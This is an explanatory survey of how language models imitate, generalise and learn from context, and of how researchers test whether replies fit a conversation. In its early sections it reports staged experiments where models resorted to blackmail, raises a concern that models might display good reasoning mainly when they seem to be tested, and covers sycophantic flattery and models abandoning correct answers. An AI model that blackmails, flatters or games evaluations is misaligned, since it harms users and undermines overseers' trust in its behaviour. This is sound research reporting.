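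Developers use the same kind of generalisation deliberately when they train an assistant's character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained models to take on characters, such as a sarcastic or a caring one. The models learned from responses in character, then from text in which they reflected on themselves and talked with copies of themselves. They were less likely to drop their characters when prompted to than models given a character by an instruction at the start of the conversation. This is some evidence that the training produced a disposition.

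*Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) compared training examples with and without reasons. In staged situations where a model could reach a goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmail, it did so in 22% of cases. Training on examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations lowered this only to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the responses to include the assistant's deliberation about its values, the rate fell to 3%. An example of good conduct is compatible with many rules, including "don't send this particular email", and a stated reason eliminates some of them. However, the model may have learned to recite good reasons in situations that look like tests. Checking this requires testing it in situations unlike the training examples.

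Training on reasoning can also have harmful effects on unrelated tasks. Ren and colleagues found that models complied with harmful requests more often after training on maths. The increase was much larger when the maths examples included the long working than when they had only the final write-up. In their working, the models generated justifications for complying, such as that the answer was "for educational purposes". Unlike in Betley and colleagues' control, the user had not given this purpose. Ren and colleagues attribute the change to the habits of reasoning, since the examples contained nothing harmful. A model that has learned to keep looking for ways round obstacles may also look for ways round its own tendency to refuse.

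### Replies that please the rater

Feedback trains a model to get high scores, but a high-scoring response is not always appropriate. In Gudibande and colleagues' study, crowd workers liked confident, well-organised answers and often missed the errors in them. If their ratings had been used as the reward, training would have reinforced the confident manner whether or not the answers were true. Sycophancy is a version of this problem in which the model tells each user what they would like to hear.

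Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to like it, and often gave up a correct answer when the user asked whether they were sure. In the human judgments that developers use to train reward models, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Such feedback rewards sycophancy, but it is probably not the only cause, because the web also contains plenty of flattery for a base model to imitate.

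An appropriate response is one that the people concerned would accept. Telling a user that her business plan is brilliant can fail to meet this definition even if she is delighted to hear it. She asked for advice because she wanted to know whether the plan would work, and by her own standards she would reject the praise if she knew that the model would have praised any plan. Her partners and her bank are also among the people concerned, and nobody asked them to rate the reply.

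In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Users can rate a reply as soon as they have read it, usually well before they know whether the advice was good.

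## Situations in which a person would have to learn something new

The neighbour could answer the tortoise owner's message at once, using what neighbours generally know. But suppose a firm asks an accountant to check a calculation that uses a branch of mathematics she has never studied. She could answer appropriately, but only after studying a textbook for some weeks. A language model given the same task may have the whole textbook in its context, but it has to answer without any change to its parameters.

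The model lacks continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters, or weights, before releasing it. An explanation a user gives in one conversation has no effect on the next unless someone saves it and puts it back into the context.

### Imitating someone who is learning

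In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation cannot supply this ability. One of his examples is a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout by starting with random weights and repeatedly changing them to score better. Suppose a developer trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to predict this program's moves as it improves over a million steps, and then freezes the transformer's weights. Over the next ten million moves, the program would keep improving and come to use strategies that the transformer had never observed. Byrnes thinks the frozen transformer would not improve in this way. The program improves because its weights change, and the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes using only the temporary activity that its context produces.

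Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying category theory, because people at both stages have written plenty of text. He doubts that it can imitate the month of learning itself, at least in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has written about.

Byrnes accepts that this is not a limit on imitation in principle. An ideal learner that could search every possible program would find the one that produced the records, including its rule for changing weights. But a real transformer can learn only functions that its layers can compute. In Foster and colleagues' terms, he denies that the set $\Pi$ of learnable rules contains the demonstrator's own rule, so their guarantee for cloning would not apply.

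The standard theory of learning from context makes a similar assumption, according to *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026). On that theory, a model treats the instructions and examples in its context as evidence about which task it faces. The right task must already have some probability from pre-training, because by Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

### The linear algebra experiment

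Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which someone removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks into the trained model's context and ask hard questions that the books do not directly answer, so that the model has to build on the ideas. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

Linear algebra studies arrays of numbers called matrices, which transform lists of numbers called vectors. For example,

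$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix triples the length of the vector $(1,1)$ without changing its direction, so $(1,1)$ is an eigenvector of the matrix. Anyone who can add and multiply can check the calculation. But most sentences in a textbook connect one such concept to another, and a reader who knows neither can't understand them.

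A person can come to understand a difficult subject by studying it. After a few weeks, her brain has changed so that she understands sentences that used to be gibberish, and she can use them to understand harder ones. A transformer computes each token by passing the context through a fixed number of layers, each of which builds on the layers below. Suppose, for illustration, that working out a new concept from its definition takes 20 layers, and that eigenvectors come fifth in a chain of concepts that each depend on the one before. The model would need 100 layers to work out what eigenvectors are, so 80 layers would not be enough.

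The model can write notes as it goes, but Byrnes regards these as extra pages of the textbook. The model still has to interpret both the book and the notes with the same weights and the same 80 layers when it predicts the next token. He points out that if a student could send her finished notes back in time, her younger self would still need the weeks of study.

Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment, but he thinks his prediction fits what people observe of current models. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and models are more likely to fail in a company's private code when it has many interlocking parts unlike anything on the internet. These observations support his prediction only weakly. Companies would want good training data even if models learned well from context, because supplying the same long context every time is expensive.

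### Can notes do the work of learning?

In the longest exchange in the discussion of Byrnes's argument, one critic replied that writing a token feeds the last layer's result back into the first layer, so a model that writes enough notes has no fixed limit on how many steps it can take in sequence. In the illustration, the model could work out the first three concepts and write a clear account of them. If this account let later passes grasp all three in 5 layers instead of 60, the remaining two concepts would bring the total to 45, well within the 80 available. The model can also draw on the stored activity it computed for earlier words, which the critic compared to updated weights. He conceded that current models are bad at forming new concepts this way and that pre-training might never teach them to do it. But he thought reinforcement learning could, by rewarding explanations that help the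 model later.

Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain careful explanations. He does not believe that any text could explain eigenvectors within a single pass to a model with no linear algebra in its weights. The stored activity is also of limited help. When the model processes a later word, for example, only the layers above 40 can use what it computed at layer 40 for an earlier word, so the lowest layers always work from something close to the raw text.

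The two sides agree about how a transformer works but disagree about how many layers a good explanation can save, which nobody has measured. The critic's case is strongest where a new concept reduces to familiar operations, as checking an eigenvector reduces to arithmetic. (*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* addresses the related question of when a model can carry out an unfamiliar task by splitting it into subtasks that pre-training covered.) Byrnes's case is stronger for the hard questions in his experiment, where the model would have to recognise that a problem calls for eigenvectors even though the question doesn't mention them.

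*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, defends notes on practical grounds. It considers a model with a million-token context window that keeps half of it free for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days. The post predicts that by then the developer will have released a better model that can inherit and condense the notes. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model receives a short file of written skills along with an unfamiliar context.

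One of the post's example notes is "This company prefers me to communicate in German", which a model that already knows German can use immediately. The author accepts that gains in intelligence, as opposed to information, would come only with the next model, and has not tested the proposed way of training models to write better notes. So the author and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to, and mostly about how much useful work requires new concepts. For many jobs, the author may well be right that little of it does.

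### Other architectures and changing weights

Another objection was that the limit comes from transformers and has little to do with imitation. A recurrent network carries a store of numbers forward and rewrites it at every step, so it can keep building on its own results for as long as the input lasts. One participant trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard method of choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and reported that it was still learning successfully at round 100. Byrnes accepts that a large enough store could in principle hold the weights of another learning system, but he thinks that training would never find this solution and that running it would take far too much computation. The slot-machine result shows that a network can learn a simple learning rule by imitation, but that rule needs little more than a count and an average for each machine, which is far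 less than forming the concepts of a new science would require.

Researchers have also trained transformers on the complete learning histories of game-playing programs. Byrnes complains that their papers do not separate learning what the teacher eventually did from learning how the teacher learned. If you watch a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, and then you win on your second, you have probably learned only your friend's final strategy. A better test would be to cut off the records while the teacher was still improving and check whether the imitator goes on to exceed the best score in them. One participant offered a graph as evidence that this had happened, but later agreed that he had misread it. Nobody else in the discussion met Byrnes's challenge with a clear case.

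Other methods write the context into the weights. One, published in February 2026, trains a second network to convert a document directly into a small set of changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes doubts that this amounts to learning new concepts. Even if it does, the method wouldn't contradict his claim about imitation, because it changes the weights by some means other than copying a demonstrator. He expects someone to eventually invent effective continual learning, with an explicit rule for updating weights. So his argument leaves open what AI systems in general will be able to do.

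### Experiments with restricted training text

Two groups have come fairly close to the linear algebra experiment by limiting what a model learns before the test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained models on English text from before 1931, gave them some example Python functions, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

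Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. It may, but mathematicians wrote about inverse functions long before 1931, so the model could have learned the idea from its training text and only the notation from the examples. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size, though all the models remained far behind models of the same design trained on the web. The models were also given examples rather than a textbook, so this was not quite the test Byrnes proposed.

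For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 88 billion tokens of text, filtered to include only concepts that American children learn up to Grade 5, at about age eleven. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model replied that it was "a cat with two faces". Putting three worked solutions for each type of maths problem into the context helped the model a little with elementary problems but not at all with problems from higher grades.

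Byrnes would predict this result, but it may also have arisen because the model was too weak to use an explanation of anything, familiar or new. When the researchers supplied explanations instead of worked solutions, the model's responses did not change, even on elementary problems. Li and colleagues caution that learning from context may be less pronounced in a model of this size than in leading models.

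Changing the weights did not help much either. After fine-tuning on elementary material, reinforcement learning produced only modest gains on the higher-grade problems, and restricting the practice problems to elementary ones made no difference. This fits the earlier finding that training on scores mostly selects from what a model can already do. Continuing next-token training on the higher-grade textbooks would be a closer parallel to the accountant's weeks of study. Li and colleagues suggest that future work introduce new material after the initial training. If the model could then solve the problems, but putting the same books in its context still didn't help, Byrnes would have much better evidence than he has now.

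### Unfamiliar material and leading models

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of the strongest models available at the start of 2026, all since surpassed. Experts wrote 500 contexts with invented, altered or obscure content, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depended on them. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, the ten models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

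These scores probably understate how well the models learn. The average task has 16.6 requirements, and a response that misses any of them fails. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement would have about a 17% chance ($0.9^{16.6}$) of solving such a task. Many of the failures also had little to do with new concepts. In one task, the context was a manual for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user asked for a function that the manual did not list. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it but left out a request for airspace clearance that the manual required. At least 33% of each model's failed responses contained formatting errors.

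The differences between types of task are more informative. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying unfamiliar regulations, but most solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical systems. Models solved an average of 11.8% of the tasks that required them to work out laws from data or reason within a simulated environment. Byrnes would expect roughly this order, since a made-up regulation mostly uses familiar ideas, while a mathematical system may define its concepts in terms of one another. But the mathematical tasks may just have been harder. Ruling this out would require equally difficult tasks on mathematics that the models already knew.

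*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of open-weight models. It found that these models can encode new meanings defined in the context but still struggle to use them, both in predicting the next token and in a separate task. This partly supports both sides of the argument about notes. A model's stored activity can carry a new concept, as the critic said, but so far that has not been enough for the model to use the concept reliably.

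### Open problems in mathematics

AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that had been open for years. Developers trained these systems by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation, so their successes don't show what imitation alone can teach and don't refute Byrnes. Some systems also had outside help in recognising success. In one case from the discussion, a proof-checking program determined whether each attempted proof was valid. Byrnes noted that people did mathematics for a very long time without such programs.

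Solving an open problem may also require no new concepts. The reply about the bath and the lettuce was probably new, but the neighbour did not have to learn anything to write it. Similarly, a new proof can combine ideas that were all in the training text, and a system that knows most published mathematics has a vast number of combinations to try.

The successes could still count against Byrnes's broader claim that reinforcement learning cannot give a model with fixed weights this ability either. To refute that claim, a system would have to develop a set of connected new concepts after its weights were fixed, and then build on them. Mathematicians can judge whether the system did this in a particular proof, provided they can see its working as well as the finished proof.

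## How tests tell a fitting response from a copied one

Most replies can't be checked like a proof, so researchers compare them with the reply one person gave in the same conversation, the way people talk in general, or what the situation seems to require. A model can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another.

### The reply somebody gave

The simplest test is to hide one message in a recorded conversation, have a model write a replacement and count the words the two have in common. This count can favor a wrong reply over an acceptable one, as an example from *Mimic and Rephrase* (Dieter, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows. The paper describes work on a chatbot that could tell customers it didn't know something and still show that it had registered the question. A customer writes, "Hmm… I'm curious as to whether the swimming pool is open after 7pm?" The best reply listed is "I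 don't know when the swimming pool is open." Two others are acceptable, though "I do not know that" is vague and "I don't know as to whether the swimming pool is open after 7pm" sounds robotic. A reply that begins "I don't know if you are curious" and then repeats the rest of the question is wrong, yet it shares more words with the best reply than "I do not know that" does.

Suppose the recorded reply happens to be the robotic one. If a model's reply has $n$ words, the recorded reply has $m$, and they share $s$, a simple measure of overlap is

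$$\frac{2s}{n+m}.$$

The wrong reply has 17 words and contains all 13 words of the recorded one, so it scores $26/30$, or 0.87. The best reply scores 0.73, and the vague one, which shares only "I" and "know", scores 0.22. BLEU, a widely used measure of this type, counts shared runs of up to four words, but that doesn't help here because the wrong reply repeats nearly all of the recorded one in the same order.

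The same thing happened with two real systems that Dieter and colleagues built to express sympathy. One used hand-written grammar rules, and the other used a neural network trained on people's replies. Their BLEU scores were almost equal, at 46.6 and 46.3. But when people judged whether each reply had picked up the right part of the message, they approved 94.4% of the rule-based replies and 76.4% of the network's. When a user complained that, according to the dentist, the insurance didn't cover dental work, the network used most of the right words but blamed the wrong party, saying it was sorry to hear that the dentist didn't cover it.

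A message usually has many acceptable replies, but the record contains only one. "Of course, I'll fetch him" would suit the tortoise's owner, but it shares almost no words with the recorded offer of a bath and a lettuce. Collecting several human replies to each message helps, though no collection will include every good answer. Low word overlap with the recorded replies is therefore weak evidence that a reply doesn't fit.

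Perfect overlap with a person's reply is not evidence of copying either. When Dieter and colleagues tested their network on customers' questions, 44.3% of its admissions of ignorance were word for word what a person had written for the same question. For example, someone asked what they would be entitled to if they won their case, and both the person and the network answered, "I do not know what you are entitled to." The network had not seen these questions in training, so it presumably built most of these replies from the question it was given. Finding out whether a reply is a copy requires comparing it with the training text, as in the measures of novelty described earlier, rather than with the person's reply in the test.

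Another test is to calculate how much probability the model gave to the person's actual reply. This is the training loss $L$, computed on conversations the model was not trained on. The model can also give other replies high probability without penalty, as long as it leaves enough for the one that occurred. But this test still rewards matching people, so a model that never gave a visitor wrong directions would score worse than one that did so as often as people do.

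### Predicting what a user will write next

In *Real or Robotic?* (2026), Ivey, Kumar and colleagues compared properties of messages instead of their exact words. They used WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between people and a chatbot. A model received a person's opening message and the chatbot's answer, then had to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would end the conversation. Nine models each did this for 2,000 English conversations with each of 46 prompts, producing 828,000 simulated responses.

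The researchers then applied 21 measures of vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the model's messages and the real users' messages across conversations. For message length, the correlation would be 1 if the model wrote longer messages exactly where the users did, and 0 if the two lengths were unrelated. The correlations were low, and they varied less between models than with the wording of the prompt. The differences between models were small, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash did no better than the open-weight models.

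This may not be a failure of imitation, since two people in the same conversation might also write quite different things. To check, twelve of the researchers attempted the task themselves. Their messages resembled the real users' more closely than the models' did in grammar, but not in vocabulary, meaning or style. For meaning and style, the researchers' correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a person can't pass a test, a model's failure on it is little evidence that the model responds differently from people.

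Some of the simulated messages were clearly odd. After the chatbot explained how to calculate a probability about blood pressure, one model, playing the user, wrote, "I feel a sense of wonder at the intricacies of the human experience." A real user might have asked for clarification, asked a related question or left. Any of these responses would be plausible even if it differed from the recorded one, but the remark about wonder is implausible whatever the recorded reply was.

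The models were also bad at predicting when people would stop replying, which can be the appropriate response. People ended 1,239 of the 2,000 conversations after the chatbot's first answer, but the models continued between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time, even though the task allowed them to end the conversation. Ivey and colleagues scored these predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted endings that were real with the share of real endings that were predicted. The models scored 0.02 to 0.21, the researchers 0.60 and a coin toss 0.55. These scores can mislead, because a program that always predicted an ending would have scored about 0.77, higher than both the models and the researchers. The stronger evidence is that the researchers predicted an ending more often when the person really had left, whereas the models predicted endings at about the same rate either way.

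Ivey and colleagues also tested the base versions of three of the models. These were better at ending conversations, perhaps because developers train assistants to answer every message, but no better in style or on the other measures. Kang and colleagues had found base models much closer to people, but mostly by comparing whole collections of messages, which does not test whether each message fits its conversation. Ivey and colleagues may also have put the base models at a disadvantage by giving them the three prompts that had worked best in the main experiment, where most of the models were instruction-tuned.

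The models did best at playing users whose opening message was already polite, long and free of typing errors, much like the models' own writing. They did no better when they had seen as many as ten earlier messages, although more of a person's writing should make it easier to infer who is speaking. The models seem to have made little use of the extra messages, so they imitated one kind of user fairly well and the rest less well.

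### Whether people can tell the difference

The Turing test avoids the need for a matching reply. Turing began with a game in which an interrogator, communicating only in writing, tries to tell a man pretending to be a woman from a real woman. As *Who are you?* (2026) explains, he proposed putting a machine in the man's place and asking whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. (His well-known figure of 70% correct after five minutes was a separate prediction about the year 2000.)

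In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then choose the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Jones and Bergen told two of the language models either only that they were taking part in a Turing test or also to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it played the character and 36% when it did not. For LLaMa-3.1-405B, the figures were 56% and 38%. In a later experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, GPT-5 reached 59% with a character, and LLaMa again reached 56%.

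The prompt did not teach the models anything about conversation in five minutes, so they must already have been able to talk like this. Without a character, they probably talked like an assistant, which interrogators recognise. The professor prompt in the TruthfulQA experiments worked similarly, by making a different speaker more probable. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to figure out what that would take.

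If a model's replies followed the human probabilities exactly, interrogators could only guess, and they would pick it as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, which means that they detected a difference between the model and the real people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The model matched interrogators' expectations of a person better than real people did.

Those expectations had little to do with giving good answers. Dolan reports that interrogators tended to judge a player human if it made small spelling mistakes, didn't know something or answered bluntly. If an interrogator asks which bus goes to the hospital, "no clue sorry" will probably help a model pass more than a correct timetable. Interrogators chose GPT-4o, which could answer a great many questions, as the human 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that works by simple rules, 23% of the time.

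Still, a model that passes must be adjusting its replies to the conversation, at least well enough not to attract attention. An interrogator can type anything, including remarks about this morning's weather or the player's previous message, so a program that took whole replies from a fixed list would soon give one that didn't fit. Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human in only 17% of the fifteen-minute games. In small talk, though, the standard is low because almost any friendly remark will do.

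The form of the test also affects the result. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model playing a character. Players guessed correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when their partner was a program. Because players judge one partner at a time, these rates depend partly on how suspicious they are. Someone who assumes every partner is human, for example, will be wrong about every program. The three-party version removes this effect by making the interrogator choose which of two partners is human.

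### A Finnish test

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finland because Finnish is less well represented in training text than English, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. To address the influence of the experimenter's prompt, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own instructions, adding only that each answer should be about as long as the human's.

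Judges wrote a question, saw an answer from a person and one from the model, and decided which was which. They did this at least three times before a final decision. Of the 36 final decisions, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong, and in three the judge was too unsure to count either way. The researchers summarise this as an identification ratio,

$$\frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{undecided}} = \frac{17-16}{36} \approx 0.03,$$

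where 0 is chance and 1 means that every judge was right. The model passed by the rule they had fixed in advance, which was that the ratio should not differ significantly from zero. With so few games, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the result is compatible with judges who are right nearly two-thirds of the time. It is still some evidence against the idea that models need a human to explain how to seem human, although matching the length of the answers removed one clue that might have given the model away.

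The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. When they relied on language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors, they were wrong more often than right, with a ratio of −0.35. The ratio was 0.14 when they looked for signs of a personal history and 0.29 when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. In one exchange that shows the problem with relying on language, a judge asked what advice the players would give to their ten-year-old selves. One answer, in casual language, was not to stress about what others think, and the other was to start exercising earlier and buy Bitcoin at eighteen. Both answers fit the question, so the judge could not have chosen between them on that basis. The judge chose the casual one as human because it was missing a comma and used a word like "gonna".

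Segersven and Henttonen argue that the test measures whether a player can display "credible membership in a particular social world". This brings the test closer to measuring appropriateness, because members of a group know standards that outsiders don't. They mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used the right slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. On this view, the result depends on the judges as much as on the model, and a pass may mean that the model is competent or that the judges were looking for the wrong things. But even a climber who spots every machine is judging who wrote the reply, not whether it is appropriate. A judge asked whether advice about a frayed rope was sound might approve the machine's answer and reject the human's.

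### What a speaker means

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. Suppose Anna asks, "Are you coming to the quiz on Friday?" and Ben replies, "I have to work." He hasn't said no, but Anna will understand that he isn't coming. In a test of implicature, the model is given the exchange and must say whether Ben means yes or no. With a base model, an experimenter can compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as continuations. Answers are judged by what people understand Ben to mean, whether a person or a model gives them.

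*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (2022) compared how well base models, trained only on large bodies of text, and several kinds of fine-tuned model resolved implicatures, which are meanings a speaker implies without stating. People resolved 86% correctly. Base models given no examples got around 60%, which the researchers describe as close to random. They concluded that large-scale pre-training alone had not yet produced this kind of understanding, though it might at a much larger scale, and that the method of fine-tuning made a difference. The low scores may partly reflect the form of the test, since without examples little in the prompt indicates that the text is an exercise in interpretation. Even so, the result is direct evidence against assuming that the base models of 2022 could recover what a speaker meant.

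*Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024) tested whether models could choose the intended meaning of lines from a Chinese sitcom, given several options. CausalLM, with 14 billion parameters, scored 78.5%, close to the human level. Most other models scored between 20% and 60%, and one with 7.1 billion parameters beat two with 13 billion. Those two often chose distractors, possibly because of irrelevant information in the scene.

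Scores have risen since then. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some leading models approach human performance on selected implicature tests, while smaller or open-source models often still take people literally or rely on shallow cues. The leading assistants have all had further training, so only a test of the largest current base models on the same items would show whether the expectation about scale was right.

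Choosing an interpretation is also easier than acting on it. A model might correctly identify "Are you in?" as a request for help and still answer, "Yes, come round whenever you like." *Implicature in Interaction* comes closer to testing whether models act on what they understand. It uses three kinds of message: indirect requests for knowledge, indirect requests for guidance or action, and expressions of feeling. When the prompt drew attention to what users might be implying, people rated the replies higher for relevance and quality than ordinary replies. This suggests that the models could do better than they normally did, and that a test of understanding alone would not have shown the difference.

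### Changing one feature of the context

A model could get Ben's answer right by learning that "I have to work" usually means no. To check, an experimenter can change Anna's question to "Will the office be open on Friday?" The same reply now means yes. A model that ignores the question will get only one of the two items right. If the experimenter gives credit only when both are right, that model scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

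The idea extends to replies of any kind. Take two contexts $x$ and $x'$ that differ in a single feature, chosen so that no reply suits both:

$$A(x) \cap A(x') = \varnothing.$$

If two contexts need different replies, no fixed reply can pass in both, however natural or common it is. In the tortoise message, the experimenter could change "heading for the road" to "asleep in next door's shed". An offer to collect him at lunchtime then becomes reasonable, but "Going out now" may still be kind, so the same reply could pass in both contexts. Adding "My sister has just caught him" is better, because it makes any promise to go and catch him wrong.

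Another sort of change tests whether a model notices that an implicature has been withdrawn. If Ben writes, "I have to work, but I'll come straight afterwards," he is no longer refusing, although the words that suggested a refusal are still there. A model that has understood the first half should revise its reading when it reaches the second. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026) concerns both recognising implicatures and this kind of cancellation.

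Some experiments described earlier were tests of this type. Chu and colleagues changed the value of the jack, and Lin, Sang and colleagues renamed the moves in Sokoban. In both cases, models trained on examples with a single fixed instruction responded as if nothing had changed. A score on the original task would not have revealed this.

Tests should also include changes that don't affect which reply is appropriate. If the tortoise becomes a hedgehog with the same owner, or the camera is above the garage, the reply should hardly change. Without such controls, an unstable model that reacted to every edit would seem sensitive to context, and the sitcom results suggest that irrelevant details do distract some models. Even with a full set of pairs, a model may react correctly for a poor reason, such as treating every "but" as a sign that the speaker has changed their mind. Experimenters can guard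 against this by wording the same change in several ways.

### Following a conversation turn by turn

Pairs of short items leave out most of what happens in a long conversation. Conversation analysts study recorded talk turn by turn to see how each turn responds to the one before. In *Stylistic (A)synchrony in Human-Machine Dyadic Interaction*, Massaro and Wicker applied this method to seven weeks of chats between ChatGPT and one student of scientific writing. They checked ChatGPT's turns against three principles from earlier work by Voss and Waring: a conversation should develop as it goes, with room for either side to change direction; turns should draw on the shared context; and each turn should be designed for its particular listener at that moment.

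ChatGPT broke all three. Early on, it repeated strings of the student's words back to them. In the fifth week, the student pointed out that its suggested structure for an introduction differed from the one taught in class. ChatGPT tried to correct itself but didn't apply the correction in later answers, and the student began quizzing it to check whether it had understood. In the seventh week, ChatGPT used the same block of text in two turns. Meanwhile, the student's messages became shorter and less careful, and the student stopped thanking it.

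The unused correction and the duplicated text are failures to fit the context, and a count of shared words or a five-minute chat with a stranger would probably miss both. Other complaints concern only how human the chatbot sounds. Massaro and Wicker count long, well-organised answers with bullet points as unnatural, but the student had asked where to find examples of data commentaries, and a list may have suited that request. Their study also covers only one student and has no human tutor for comparison. People often write more casually as weeks go by, so the change in the student's style may not have been a reaction to the chatbot. Massaro and Wicker also suggest that the student's very short messages gave ChatGPT little to adapt to.

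Repeating a person's words is a fault in this study because a student waiting for an answer gains nothing from hearing the question again. Dieter and colleagues trained their chatbot to repeat a customer's words for a different purpose, which was to name the thing it didn't know. In customer service, this repetition replaced a standard apology for not having understood. Customers who received the apology had kept rewording questions that the chatbot could never answer. Once it named what it didn't know, they usually thanked it and asked something else or left.

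In both studies, the other person's next message is evidence about the reply. Thanks, a repeated question or a correction shows whether that person accepted it, and researchers can collect this evidence without asking for ratings. The evidence is sometimes hard to interpret, because a user who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up, and someone pleased by flattery will also say thanks.

### A test that would isolate imitation

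None of these tests was designed to find out what imitation alone can do. A better experiment would use a base model whose training text is public. The experimenter would gather messages that a particular community wrote after the training text was collected, and remove any that closely matched something in the training text. The model would see each remaining message in an ordinary transcript that made the roles clear, with no instructions about how to behave.

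For each message, the experimenter would collect four replies:

- the model's reply;
- a reply from a member of the community;
- the reply that followed the most similar message in the training text, which is the best that a lookup table could offer;
- a member's reply to some other message, chosen at random.

Members of the same community would then read the replies without knowing where they came from, and say whether each would be acceptable at that point in the conversation. They would not have to guess whether a machine was involved. The readers must be members because somebody from Dallas can't judge how a guest should behave in Tokyo.

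Suppose they accepted 90% of the members' replies, 85% of the model's, 40% of those from the lookup table and 15% of the random ones. The random replies show how often a reply is acceptable whatever the message, and the members' replies show how well people do. A model at 85% would have learned much more than a table of old replies could supply. If the model and the table both scored 40%, copying would be enough to explain the model's score. With 400 messages, a five-point gap between the model and the members would be barely large enough to rule out chance, so a small study could not show that the two were equal. Testing the model on pairs of messages that differ in one feature would then help identify which parts of the context it had used.

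Each existing study has some of these elements. Kang and colleagues tested base models, and Davydov and colleagues searched the training text of the models they tested, but neither group asked people whether the replies fitted their conversations. Saakyan and colleagues asked writers whether expressions made sense in context, which is a lower standard than being acceptable to the people concerned. The Turing tests used live conversations, and the Finnish judges knew the local way of talking, but the models had been trained well beyond imitation and the judges had to decide who was human.

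The oldest study, of Dieter and colleagues' chatbot for admitting ignorance, may come closest to the full design. Apart from some information about words, which came from other text, the chatbot learned only by imitating human replies to 6,435 questions. It was then tested on separate questions, and people judged whether each reply had picked up the right part of the question. They approved 92.4% of the chatbot's replies and 93.1% of the human ones, but only 49.5% of the replies from a version that could not copy words from the customer's question. When asked about heating water in a particular make of teapot, this version referred to "a tsunami machine". The successful version did copy words, but it took them from the context and had learned from examples which ones to take.

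That task is very narrow, since the network always had to express the same thing, and a response counted as appropriate if it mentioned the right topic. Crowd workers could judge that without knowing any local customs. Repeating the experiment with condolences, invitations and complaints would be a far stronger test of imitation. Because models with public training text already exist, much of the work would be finding people from each community to read the replies.

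## How people learn from imitation

Dieter and colleagues' chatbot learned from examples which of a customer's words to repeat. Children learning to talk face a larger version of this problem, because they have to make up their own sentences from the ones they hear. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether children could learn to do this by imitation. They have also found that children who watch someone act often copy something other than the person's movements.

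### Skinner, Chomsky and Bandura

B. F. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) sorts utterances by what prompts them. A child who hears "biscuit" and says "biscuit" is giving an echoic response, which sounds like the speech that prompted it. If she hears "two plus two" and says "four", her response is intraverbal, because she has answered the speech instead of repeating it. Skinner explained both by reinforcement, meaning consequences that make a response more likely. A rat presses a bar more often if food follows, and a child says "four" more readily if her parents have responded well to it before.

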